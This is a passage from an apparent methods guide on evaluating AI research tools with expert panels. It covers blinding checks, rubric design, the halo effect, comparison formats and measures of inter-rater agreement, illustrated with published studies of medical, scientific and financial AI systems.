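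With citations visible, the lead grew on every dimension. Some of this is reasonable, since physicians can judge sources much better when they can see them. The 21-point growth in the lead on completeness is harder to explain, because the text of the answers was the same. Physicians may have counted references as part of a complete answer, or good references may have improved their impression of everything else. They may also have recognised OpenEvidence and trusted it more.

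The rivals' results are weak evidence that physicians were judging the citations themselves, at least on verifiability, rather than rewarding OpenEvidence's name. Showing citations moved Claude's verifiability margin from −8.6 to −34.0 and Gemini's from 0.5 to −20.0, while GPT-5.5's rose from −18.0 to −5.7, though with wide intervals. If physicians had only been rewarding the name, all three margins should have fallen.

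OpenEvidence's largest lead in the text-only group was on source quality, even though the physicians there couldn't see the citations. They may have relied on guidelines and journals mentioned in the text, or on a general impression of authority. In either case, the source-quality score means something different in this group than in the other.

OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was about 11 points larger among account holders than among other physicians. A rough 95% interval for this difference is 1 to 21 points, assuming the two groups are independent. Loyalty is one explanation, but physicians who like this style of answer are also more likely to have opened an account. Even if loyalty explained the whole difference, the 22.6-point lead among other physicians would remain, with an interval from 15.4 to 29.7. Loyalty therefore probably doesn't explain why OpenEvidence won, though it may have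 enlarged the lead.

These user figures combine both displays. Comparing account holders with others separately under each display would be more informative. If the gap between the two groups were wider with citations shown, recognition would be a more likely cause. But the citation group had only 49 physicians, so the estimate would be imprecise.

The physicians were not told which systems they were comparing, but the invitations may have revealed one before the survey began. OpenEvidence emailed the invitations and paid the physicians, although none of the paper's authors worked for it. If the emails visibly came from OpenEvidence, the physicians could probably have guessed that it was one of the systems.

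### Asking the raters to guess

To test the blinding directly, the organisers show each rater some of the reports again and ask which system wrote each one, how sure the rater is and what the answer is based on. "Don't know" should be an option. The organisers wait until all the ratings are in, because asking earlier would prompt the raters to look for clues.

The exact binomial test checks whether the raters guessed better than chance. If each of *n* guesses has probability *p* of being right by luck, the probability of exactly *k* correct guesses is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* guesses out of *n*. The one-sided p-value is the sum of these probabilities for every *k* from the observed number of correct guesses up to *n*.

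Suppose 15 raters each see one pair of reports and say which one System A wrote. If they are guessing at random, there are 2^15, or 32,768, equally likely patterns of right and wrong guesses, and 576 of them have 12 or more right. The one-sided p-value for 12 correct guesses is therefore 0.018, and doubling it to allow for unusually low results gives a two-sided p-value of 0.035. Eleven correct guesses would give a two-sided p-value of 0.12, which is not significant. If raters have to name one of four systems instead, the probability that each guess is right by chance is 0.25.

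A panel this small can easily miss a leak. If each rater had a 70% chance of guessing correctly, 12 or more would do so only about 30% of the time. Collecting several guesses from each rater helps less than it seems to, because a rater who has noticed one telltale phrase will base every guess on it.

The test also doesn't measure the size of a leak. Clinical trials often measure this with Bang's blinding index, which Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025) explain in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*. The index for each system is the number of correct guesses minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of answers, including "don't know". It runs from −1 (everyone wrong) through 0 (equal numbers of correct and wrong guesses) to 1 (everyone right). Researchers often treat values between −0.2 and 0.2 as good blinding, but that cutoff is only a convention.

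Here is an invented example with two systems and 20 guesses about each:

| Reports by | Guessed A | Guessed B | Don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 11 | 5 | 4 | (11 − 5)/20 = 0.30 |
| System B | 9 | 6 | 5 | (6 − 9)/20 = −0.15 |

Raters also tended to guess "A" when B wrote the report, so the 0.30 overstates any leak. The sum of the two indices, 0.15, measures how much the guesses differed between the systems. There are also too few guesses to settle much. Even if the guesses are independent, the 95% interval for the 0.30 runs from −0.07 to 0.67.

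An acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed shows why both indices are necessary. All 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed that it was real, which gives an index of 1. Of the 21 who had the sham treatment, 19 also guessed that it was real, which gives an index of −0.81. The two indices sum to only 0.19 because most patients in both groups believed they had received real acupuncture.

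The sum also gives a rough estimate of the bias. Bang (2016), in *Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios*, simulated trials in which patients who thought they had the treatment reported outcomes 0.2 higher on average, and those who thought they had the control reported them 0.2 lower. With an index of 0.4 in both groups and no real effect, the trials showed a false difference of 0.16, which is 0.2 multiplied by the sum of the indices. In the invented example, if raters add a quarter of a point when they believe a report is by A and take off a quarter when they believe it is by B, the bias is 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.04 points. That is negligible on a five-point scale, but with a sum of 1 the bias would be a quarter of a point.

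A large study can detect a failure of blinding that is too small to matter much. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, cardiologists guessed whether a human or an AI had made the first assessment of 3,495 heart scans. They were right 1,130 times, wrong 845 times and unsure for the rest. Chance alone would almost never produce such an imbalance, but the blinding indices for the two groups were only 0.075 and 0.088.

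### When a correct guess is not a leak

Raters may use a report's quality to guess who wrote it. A rater who expects AI reports to be worse than human ones will guess that the weaker report is AI-written, and will be right whenever the AI report is weaker, even if its style contains no clues.

People seem to treat liking a work of art as a sign that a human made it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test of 50 pictures, 26 of them made by AI. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to say that a human had made a picture when it was their favourite, after allowing for differences between people and between pictures. The paper also reanalysed a poetry experiment in which readers rated each poem before guessing its source. Each extra point on a seven-point scale went with an increase of 11.5 percentage points in the chance of guessing that the poet was human.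 Believing that a human made something may also make people like it more, and these data cannot fully separate the two effects.

A recent medical study shows how hard raters' guesses about authorship can be to interpret. *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder* (Jonathan, Jaroszewski and colleagues, 2026) compared treatment plans for people who are distressed by imagined or slight flaws in their appearance. Each plan listed ten feared situations for the patient to face, in order of difficulty. GPT-5 wrote 72 of the plans and specialists wrote 18. Three psychologists rated all 90 after hearing a cover story that trainees had written them, so they had no reason to think about AI.

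The researchers then revealed that AI had written some of the plans and showed the psychologists 18 pairs, each with one plan by GPT-5 and one by a specialist for the same case. The psychologists picked out the AI plan in 17 of 54 attempts (31.5%), significantly worse than chance (p = 0.009). Bang's index would be (17 − 37)/54, or −0.37.

Most of this came from one person. The three psychologists got 10, 6 and 1 of the 18 pairs right, and without the last of them the total was 16 of 36, which is consistent with guessing. The third psychologist's 17 wrong answers out of 18 were not random guesses, and may have come from seeing a consistent difference between the plans and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Jonathan and colleagues suggest that raters expected AI to do worse and used quality as a clue to the source. But the AI plan was always at the top of the screen, so anyone who tended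 to pick the lower plan as the AI's would also have been wrong nearly every time. Randomising the positions would have ruled this out.

The same group had earlier studied GPT-4's plans for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and raters identified the AI versions 67% to 94% of the time. The specialists' plans also scored clearly higher, so the raters may have recognised GPT-4's style or simply picked the worse plan.

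Researchers can separate these explanations better by testing the blinding on people who are not on the panel. Regular users of the products could try to name the source of each report from its layout alone, with the words replaced by "xxx" as in Sun and colleagues' experiment. Others could read short passages on topics outside their field, whose quality they would find harder to judge. If these readers can still name the systems, they are recognizing the style. Running this test before the experts rate the reports leaves time to improve the template.

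## Defining quality and putting it on a scale

Blinded raters still need a definition of quality. If a study asks only for a score out of 5, readers can't tell which qualities each expert rewarded. Most studies therefore split quality into dimensions and give raters a scale for each.

### What studies ask raters to score

In *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), experts compared AI answers about the scientific literature with answers by other scientists. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) compared reports on companies by four AI research agents with reports by professional stock analysts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged the criticisms in human and AI peer reviews. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a separate list of weighted criteria for each research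 task.

The table lists these alongside the medical comparison by Feng and colleagues. An anchor is anything that defines a point on the scale for the rater.

| Study | Dimensions | Scale | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asai and colleagues | Organisation, coverage, relevance, usefulness | 1 to 5, plus a preference between two answers | A description of every point |
| Haque and colleagues | Comprehensiveness, coherence, quality of assumptions, analytical depth | Poor, fair, good, excellent | A description of every grade, with examples and rules that cap the grade |
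| Kim and colleagues | Correctness, significance, sufficiency of evidence | Yes or no for correctness and evidence, three levels for significance | A definition of each level |
| Sharma and colleagues | 20 to 43 criteria written for each task | Met, partly met or not met | The criterion itself |
| Feng and colleagues | Accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, completeness, verifiability | Which of two answers is better | The other answer |

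Some of these dimensions, such as accuracy and citation support, are matters of fact that an expert can check by opening the sources. Two experts who check carefully should usually agree, but raters don't always check. In Asai and colleagues' study, GPT-4o answered without searching the literature, and an automated check showed that only about 1% of its citations on these questions supported the text. The experts, who spent about five minutes on each comparison, still rated 70% of its answers useful. An answer counted as useful if it scored at least 4 out of 5, and the anchor for a 4 describes "a great set of papers highly related to my question". If accuracy matters, raters need time to check it and a fixed number of claims to check, like the five per report in Elicit's study.

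Raters have to use their own judgment to score depth, insight and significance, because they can't look up whether an idea is important. When two scientists in Kim and colleagues' study judged the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct but only 60% of the time on how significant it was. Some of that difference arises because significance was rated on three levels and correctness on two, and a third level leaves more room to disagree.

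Usefulness and time saved are forecasts, like the hours that Elicit's evaluators expected to save, and most studies never find out whether they were right. Equity research is unusual because companies later publish the figures that the reports tried to forecast, so Haque and colleagues could measure all three kinds of quality. These are their results for reports modelled on those of one investment firm:

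| Author | Judged quality (1 to 4) | Claims supported by the cited source | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional analysts | 2.84 | Not comparable | 17.1% |
| Gemini | 2.31 | 69.6% | 23.1% |
| Perplexity | 2.12 | 75.6% | 27.6% |
| OpenAI | 2.02 | 86.0% | 21.5% |
| Grok | 2.02 | 53.2% | 17.5% |

Gemini's agent wrote the best AI reports by judged quality but came third when software checked the claims. OpenAI's and Grok's agents shared last place on judged quality, but OpenAI's had the best-supported claims and Grok's made the best forecasts of the four. If a study had used only one of these measures, the winner would have depended on which one it used.

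The quality grades came from an LLM judge, GPT-5, because a human annotator needed tens of hours to grade a report. Eight experts graded a sample of 32 AI reports, and GPT-5's grading matched theirs for 80% of the report pairs. The agents wrote their reports after the analysts had published, sometimes after the real results were out. They were told to ignore later information, but hindsight may have helped their forecasts.

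### Writing a dimension

Each dimension should cover one property. Asai and colleagues' coverage scale combines the number of lines of research an answer discusses with the amount of detail it gives on each, so an answer that covers thirty papers in one line each has no obvious score. The top score on their relevance scale also requires "enough depth and coverage", so a narrow answer can lose marks on both scales for the same fault.

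Each scale point should describe something the rater can recognise. On Asai and colleagues' usefulness scale, a 3 means the answer offered at least two or three helpful papers the rater hadn't known about, but the rater would still have to read them. This is much better than "moderately useful". The top point is weaker because it depends on whether the rater can "fully trust the answer". That is partly a matter of accuracy, and a careful scientist might never give that score.

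Sharma and colleagues show how a vague criterion can be made usable. The first draft of one criterion, for a question about social media, reads, "Did it talk about different stuff like politics?" After two more experts revised it, the criterion required at least five areas of society, with examples. Two raters could easily disagree about whether a report meets the first draft, but both can count the areas it covers. A report with five shallow paragraphs would also pass, so raters still need to judge depth.

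Here is an invented scale for how well a report covers the main lines of research:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves out most of the main lines of research |
| 2 | Leaves out at least one line that a specialist would expect in any overview |
| 3 | Includes every main line, but misses a key paper or result in at least one |
| 4 | Includes every main line and the key papers in each |

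Raters would list the omissions before choosing a score. They would also see a worked example, such as a report on preventing migraine that covers older drugs and nerve stimulation thoroughly but omits antibody treatments. That report gets a 2, however well written. Haque and colleagues give their judge similar examples for analytical depth. A report is "fair" if it only attributes a bank's higher interest income to higher yields, and "good" if it estimates how far a cut in interest rates would reduce earnings per share.

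Haque and colleagues chose four grades instead of a ten-point scale because they expected more consistent grading. But a short scale can make it hard to distinguish the best systems. In Asai and colleagues' study, GPT-4o averaged 4.63 out of 5 for organisation, so a better-organised system could have scored at most 0.37 points higher. If raters used whole numbers, at least 63% of GPT-4o's individual scores must have been fives.

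A pilot catches many of these problems with little effort. Three or four raters score the same half-dozen reports, including a poor one and the best available, and then compare their reasons. The organisers rewrite any anchor that raters understood differently, and add a more demanding top point to the scale if too many reports reached the old one. They should leave the pilot reports out of the main study because the raters have already discussed them.

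### The halo effect

Even well-written dimensions can end up measuring the same thing because of the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences every score. A rater who enjoys a clear, confident report may give it high marks for accuracy without checking its claims.

Asai and colleagues' results may include an example. To test whether experts preferred longer answers, the researchers took OpenScholar's answers to 50 of the questions and had GPT-4o cut them to about 333 words, less than half the usual length. The short answers scored an average of 4.6 for coverage, while the full-length answers to all the questions averaged 4.4. A summary can't cover more than the text it summarises, so the experts may have been rewarding a tidier answer. The 50 questions could also have been easier, or the raters more generous.

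High correlations between dimensions are the usual warning sign of a halo effect, in which a rater's general opinion of a report influences their scores on separate dimensions. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such tendency. High correlations don't prove a halo effect, since a good system may really be both accurate and deep, but comparing raters helps to distinguish the two explanations. Suppose one rater's depth scores have a correlation of 0.8 with their own accuracy scores, but only 0.3 with another rater's depth scores for the same reports. The first rater's depth scores then probably reflect a general opinion of each report more than its depth.

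Overlapping definitions also produce correlations between scores on different dimensions. Under Haque and colleagues' rules, a report that never tests its forecasts against different scenarios can get no more than "good" for comprehensiveness, "fair" for assumptions and "good" for depth. This one omission limits the scores on three of the four dimensions, even if the judge has no general impression of the report.

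Several precautions reduce the halo effect. Haque and colleagues use a separate prompt for each dimension, tell the judge to ignore style on some of them, and require it to extract evidence from the report. Human raters can do much the same by noting their evidence before they score and giving any overall score last. Dividing the work is a stronger precaution, because if one group checks claims and another judges depth, a reader's enjoyment of the argument can't raise the accuracy score.

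Correlated dimensions matter most when someone counts them up. A company may announce that its product won on all seven dimensions, as if seven separate tests had reached the same result. If the dimensions are equally noisy and every pair has a correlation of *r*, then *k* dimensions carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Seven dimensions with a correlation of 0.8 between each pair are equivalent to 7/5.8, or about 1.2, independent dimensions. Adding more dimensions of the same kind could never raise that number above 1.25.

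One system can also lead on every dimension by chance, especially when the dimensions are correlated. If two systems are equally good and the chance gaps between their scores are independent across seven dimensions, one or the other will lead on all seven in one study out of 64, on average. If those gaps have correlations of 0.8, this will happen in about half of all studies. It is safer to name one main dimension in advance and use the others to describe where the systems differ.

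### Scores, comparisons and rankings

Besides absolute ratings and pairwise comparisons, a study can use a forced ranking, in which raters put a whole set of reports in order. The table shows what each format involves for four reports on one question.

| Format | What it measures | Work | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute rating | How good each report is against a described standard | Four readings | Standards drift, and good reports crowd together at the top |
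| Pairwise comparison | Which of two reports the rater prefers | Six pairs, if the study covers them all | No information on the size of the gap, and no sign that both reports are bad |
| Forced ranking | The order of the whole set | Four readings, but the rater must keep all four in mind | The same as for pairs, and raters must invent an order for equal reports |

Standards drift when a rater's idea of a 4 changes during the study. Someone who begins with three poor reports may give a decent one a 5, then wish they had saved the 5 for something better. Pairwise comparison largely avoids this because the same person judges both reports together. It also has no ceiling, since a rater can still prefer one excellent report to another.

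But a comparison leaves out information that a buyer would want. If System A beats System B on every question, the results look the same whether it wins by a little or a lot, and they don't show whether either system is reliable enough to use. Rankings are also hard to interpret, because second place among four strong systems means something different from second place among four weak ones.

The simplest summary of pairwise results is the win difference, the measure behind OpenEvidence's leads in Feng and colleagues' study:

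Win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

Suppose System A wins 18 of 40 comparisons, loses 12 and ties 10. Its win difference is (18 − 12)/40, or 15 percentage points. The difference would also be 15 points if A had won six, lost none and tied 34, but then experts could rarely tell the two systems apart. A study should therefore publish wins, ties and losses as well as the difference. With more than two systems, a statistical model can combine the pairwise results into a single ranking.

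### OpenScholar against human experts

OpenScholar searches 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer with citations, then criticises and revises it. To test it, Asai and colleagues had 12 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers write 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine and answer them without AI. Each answer took about 56 minutes.

Sixteen experts then compared these answers with those of three systems: GPT-4o alone, OpenScholar running on GPT-4o, and OpenScholar running on a small model with 8 billion parameters. Twelve of the 16 had also written answers, but nobody judged answers to their own questions. One to three experts scored both answers in each pair on each dimension, then chose the better one or called a tie. The brackets below show how far each system scored above or below the human answers.

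| System | Organisation | Coverage | Relevance | Rated useful | Won / tied / lost | Win difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 4.63 (+0.4) | 4.06 (−0.2) | 4.50 (−0.1) | 69.7% (−13.9) | 31.9 / 13.8 / 54.2% | −22.3 |
| OpenScholar, small model | 3.82 (−0.3) | 4.30 (+0.7) | 4.00 (−0.4) | 72.1% (+8.7) | 50.8 / 12.3 / 36.9% | +13.9 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 4.47 (+0.8) | 4.38 (+0.9) | 4.30 (0.0) | 80.0% (+22.5) | 70.0 / 6.8 / 23.2% | +46.8 |

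OpenScholar with GPT-4o clearly did best in the comparisons. GPT-4o alone lost more comparisons than it won, yet it had the highest average across the three quality scores, at 4.40 against 4.38 and 4.04 for the other two systems.

One reason is that the experts' standards seem to have depended on what they were comparing. Subtracting the gaps in the table gives the human answers an average coverage score of about 4.3 beside GPT-4o's answers and 3.5 beside those of OpenScholar with GPT-4o. Experts rated 84% of the human answers useful in the first comparison and 58% in the second. These were the same 108 answers, so they probably seemed less thorough next to longer, better-referenced ones, although different raters may explain part of the change. Comparing systems by their gap to the human answers is therefore safer than comparing their raw scores. Having raters score the first report before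 they open the second would also help, provided the order is random.

The experts also seem to have cared more about coverage than about the other two dimensions. Averaged over all three, the scores for GPT-4o alone and OpenScholar's small model were almost level with those for the human answers, but their win differences were −22 and +14 respectively. OpenScholar's small model was ahead on coverage and behind on the other two. Asai and colleagues read 59 of the experts' explanations and found coverage given as a key reason in 29% and organisation in 12%.

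Length alone probably doesn't explain the result. OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the human ones, but the shortened answers still won or tied 75% of their comparisons, against 77% for the full-length version. Some wins could have turned into ties, though, which the combined figure wouldn't show.

*Nature* published the journal version in February 2026 (Ai2, *Now in Nature*, 2026). According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026), experts preferred the two versions of OpenScholar 51% and 70% of the time and GPT-4o 31% of the time, almost exactly as in the preprint. But the reported average lengths rose from 716 and 579 words in the preprint to 1,447 and 706 for the two OpenScholar versions, and from 290 to 424 for the human answers.

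The headline overstates the result, because the experts compared short answers that had taken a scientist about an hour, while a real literature review may take months. In the preprint, the small model won 51% of its comparisons, lost 37% and tied 12%, so the 51% figure alone can make the result look closer to a coin toss than it was.

### Are pairwise judgments more accurate than rubrics?

People sometimes argue that comparisons are more accurate than scores as well as easier. Kim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues for a version of this claim, that pairwise comparisons by language models picked out high-impact papers better than averaged ratings did.

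This is rather weak support for using comparisons in an expert panel. The judges were language models, which may be worse than people at applying a scale consistently. The test was also whether they could identify high-impact papers, and a sound report on a narrow question may never have much impact. The comparisons were tested against averaged ratings, and a method that beats a vague score out of 10 could easily do worse than a detailed rubric with thirty specific criteria.

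Sharma and colleagues argue for such criteria. Their 101 tasks have 2,593 of them, some with negative weights. In one example, a report earns 5 points for covering enough areas of society and none for regulation, which it doesn't discuss. It loses 2 points, out of a maximum penalty of 4, for making some sweeping claims without citations, so its total is 3. From these scores, the assistant's developer knows exactly what to fix, which they couldn't learn from a lost pairwise comparison. If two reports both ignored regulation, both would miss those points, but one would still win a pairwise comparison.

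Building a benchmark this detailed took more than 2,800 hours, or over an hour per criterion. Most of its "experts" had a strong technical background and knew the general area but weren't specialists in each topic, so the criteria may miss what a specialist would consider essential.

A method can be called "more accurate" only if there is a right answer to compare its results with. Citation support has a right answer, so a rubric or direct check is the better tool for it. When the aim is to learn which of two good reports researchers prefer, the preference itself is the outcome, and it makes more sense to ask for it directly than to rebuild it from criteria and guessed weights. A sensible panel study can use comparisons for its main result and add one or two anchored scores to show whether the preferred report was good or only better than the other.

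### How a weighted total hides a trade-off

When a study combines several scores per report into one, the result can depend heavily on how they are combined, as Kim and colleagues' study shows. In that study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They first decided whether each criticism was correct. They then rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and judged whether those with at least marginal significance had enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human review of each paper.

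| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Top marks on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Worst-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

All three AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms dealt with more important problems. If an editor wants a single number each for GPT-5.2 and the best human, based on correctness and significance, putting significance on a scale of 0 to 100 gives 80.5 and 69.5, respectively.

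| Weights (correctness / significance) | GPT-5.2 | Best-rated human |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 83.4 | 80.9 |
| 80 / 20 | 85.1 | 87.7 |

GPT-5.2 wins when the dimensions are weighted equally and loses when correctness counts for 80% of the total, with the order changing at about 64%. Both sets of weights are reasonable. Someone checking their own draft may accept a few false alarms to find one serious flaw, while an editor who must defend every criticism to the author may not. The data can't show which of them is right, so researchers who want a total score should fix the weights before seeing the scores and also publish the scores for each dimension.

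A plain average is also a choice of weights. In Haque and colleagues' comparison of forecasts, professional analysts had an overall error of 17.1%, only slightly lower than the 17.5% of Grok's agent. The analysts were far more accurate on four of the six financial measures, including revenue and net income, but their 52% error on free cash flow (the cash left over after investment) cancelled most of that advantage.

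Another approach is to set minimum standards, so that strength on one dimension can't make up for failure on another. Haque and colleagues cap a report at "fair" for comprehensiveness if two or more important claims lack a citation or rely on outdated information. Kim and colleagues apply a similar rule in the last column of their results, where they count only criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported. GPT-5.2 beat the best human on this measure by a margin that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009).

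But that measure is a percentage, so it doesn't show how many useful criticisms an author received. The AI reviewers could make at most five points per paper, while human reviews averaged nearly nine. The best-rated humans received top marks on all three dimensions 544 times, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2.

This may help explain the scientists' overall verdicts. They judged that GPT-5.2's review matched or exceeded the best human review 48.6% of the time, so they still preferred the human review slightly more than half the time. They probably knew which reviews came from AI, since the survey asked them about the AI reviewers as a group, and this could have influenced their verdicts. Kim and colleagues say that the overall verdicts closely track the combined scores. The two measures do put the three AI reviewers in a broadly similar order, but they differ on whether GPT-5.2 beats the best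 human.

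## Measuring how far the experts agree

Even with clear definitions of quality, two experts can score the same report very differently. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), three AI tools (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's NotebookLM) each wrote a synthesis of the same 102 articles on the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Each tool organised its synthesis around ten set themes.

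Two experts scored the syntheses without knowing which tool had written which. They rated each theme from 1 to 5 for writing quality, depth, veracity, insight and usefulness. Each expert gave 50 ratings per synthesis, or 300 in all. Reviewer A had led a published human review of the same 102 articles. Reviewer B studies severe storms but did not work on that review.

| | Claude | NotebookLM | Codex | Mean |
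|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 4.32 | 3.68 | 3.34 | 3.78 |
| Reviewer B | 2.82 | 2.78 | 2.92 | 2.84 |
| Average of the two | 3.57 | 3.23 | 3.13 | 3.31 |

The reviewers gave exactly the same score 24% of the time and came within one point of each other 67% of the time. Claude had the highest average score, but only because of Reviewer A. Reviewer B put Codex first, though B's three means were within 0.14 points of one another, which is close to having no preference. Reviewers who spread their scores widely have more influence on an average, so A's opinion largely decided the result.

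Al Kalbani and colleagues declined to rank the tools. They thought two reviewers were too few to test for statistical significance, and acknowledged that reviewer A might be too close to the subject to be impartial. With a panel of two, they sensibly based their conclusions only on what both reviewers found. For example, both scored every tool higher for veracity than for insight.

### Harshness and preference

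Reviewer A's scores were 0.94 points higher than B's on average. Harshness cancels out here because both reviewers scored every tool, and subtracting each reviewer's own mean removes it:

| | Claude | NotebookLM | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | +0.54 | −0.10 | −0.44 |
| Reviewer B | −0.02 | −0.06 | +0.08 |

The remaining disagreement is about which tool is better. Claude leads Codex by 0.98 points in A's ratings and trails by 0.10 in B's, and adjusting for harshness cannot reconcile those results. Such disagreement also increases the number of raters a study needs.

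A difference in harshness between raters becomes a serious problem when they score different systems. If A had scored only Claude and B only Codex, Claude would have won by 1.40 points. If they had swapped systems, Codex would have won by 0.52 points.

The gap between the reviewers also depended on what they were judging. Averaged over the three tools, A's scores were only 0.37 points higher than B's for veracity, but 1.2 points higher for insight and almost 1.3 points higher for usefulness. Both reviewers could check veracity against the articles, but each needed a personal standard for how much insight deserves a 4.

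### Four measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same score, or scores within a stated distance of each other. It is easy to understand, but raters can often agree by chance, especially if they use only a few points on the scale.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *P*o is the observed agreement and *P*e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each score, then:

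κ = (*P*o − *P*e) / (1 − *P*e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and negative for less than that. Unweighted kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as the same size of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa penalises larger gaps more, usually by squaring them, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreement instead of agreement. *Mind2Report* (2026), which tests a system that writes commercial reports, uses it to check experts' annotations. With *D*o as the observed disagreement and *D*e as the disagreement expected by chance:

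α = 1 − *D*o / *D*e

Alpha works for any number of raters and for categories, ordered scales or numerical scores. It can also be calculated when some ratings are missing, so it suits the many studies in which no rater reads everything.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports:

ICC = *V*reports / (*V*reports + *V*harshness + *V*residual)

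Each *V* is a variance, the square of a standard deviation. *V*harshness measures how much raters differ in their average scores, and *V*residual covers everything else, including raters' differing opinions of particular reports. This version measures "absolute agreement". Leaving out *V*harshness gives the "consistency" version, which measures only whether raters space the reports' scores the same way.

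| Measure | Suitable data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Any scores or choices | Ignores luck |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters and an ordered scale | Can be very low when nearly every report gets the same score |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, with gaps in the data | Counts harshness as disagreement |
| ICC | Numerical scores, ideally from raters who all read the same reports | Falls when the reports are similar in quality |

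These measures can give very different impressions of the same scores. Suppose one rater gives five reports 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2, and another gives them 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Agreement within one point | 100% |
| Weighted kappa, squared gaps | 0.68 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared gaps | 0.65 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.72 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |

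Someone choosing between systems can rely on the consistency ICC here, because these raters never disagree about which report is better. Absolute agreement matters for a claim that a product "scores at least 4". Both versions are worth calculating, because a consistency ICC larger than the absolute one is a sign of systematic differences between raters (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019, *Intraclass correlation*).

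### What averaging can do

A panel's average is more reliable than one person's score because some of the raters' differences cancel out. If the reliability of a single rater, usually the ICC, is *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over *k* similar raters:

*R* = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

| One rater | Three raters | Five raters | Fifteen raters |
|---|---|---|---|
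| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

A reliability of 0.3 is poor by most standards, but the average of fifteen such raters would be quite stable. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health problems. The ICC was 0.269 for a single psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of three, which is what the formula predicts.

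Reporting only the averaged figure can therefore hide a lot of disagreement. For the five LLM judges they tested with a simple overall prompt, Han and colleagues report both figures, a reliability of 0.48 for one judge and 0.82 for the average of five. Readers who see a reliability of 0.8 or more should check how many raters' scores were averaged.

Even when an average is almost perfectly reliable, it describes only the items people rated. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, one group of 265 people judged the completeness of six items. The ICC was 0.51 for a single rater, and the reliability of the group's average rounds to 1.00. Another 265 similar people would probably give those six items almost the same averages, but we couldn't learn much about a seventh item from either group's ratings.

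The Spanish plume study has the same limitation, because it covered one weather pattern and ran each tool once.

The ICC can also be high because raters agree about which questions are difficult, even if they disagree about which system is better. For example, if every rater gives low scores to the reports on one difficult question, the ICC across all the reports rises. To check for this, the analyst can subtract each rater's score for System B from their score for System A on each question, then calculate the ICC of the differences. This ICC measures agreement about the comparison, but it may be low simply because A's lead is much the same on every question.

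### How a figure can flatter

Feng and colleagues' comparison of medical AI tools shows how much the choice of measure matters. Two physicians comparing the same pair of answers in the same display agreed 74.1% to 76.9% of the time, depending on the quality dimension. But weighted kappa was only 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the dimensions, and 0.09 on verifiability.

The percentages are high partly because "agreement" meant coming within one point on a five-point scale, which ran from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with "about equal" in the middle. A physician who chose "about equal" counted as agreeing with everyone who hadn't chosen an extreme. Two people picking at random among the three middle options would agree 78% of the time by this definition, slightly more often than the physicians did.

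Feng and colleagues call the four higher kappas "moderate to high", which is generous. On the widely used scale that Kim and colleagues apply to their own results, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are only "fair" and 0.09 is "slight". These labels are conventions, so it is better to publish the kappas and let readers judge the level of agreement.

OpenEvidence's lead stands despite the low agreement among physicians. One physician's preference is a poor guide to another's, so the result depends on having many comparisons. With more than a thousand, a modest shared preference can still show up clearly in the average.

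Chance-corrected figures can mislead in the other direction when nearly all the ratings are the same. Kim and colleagues published two such figures alongside percentage agreement for the 908 criticisms that two scientists judged:

| Dimension | Percentage agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
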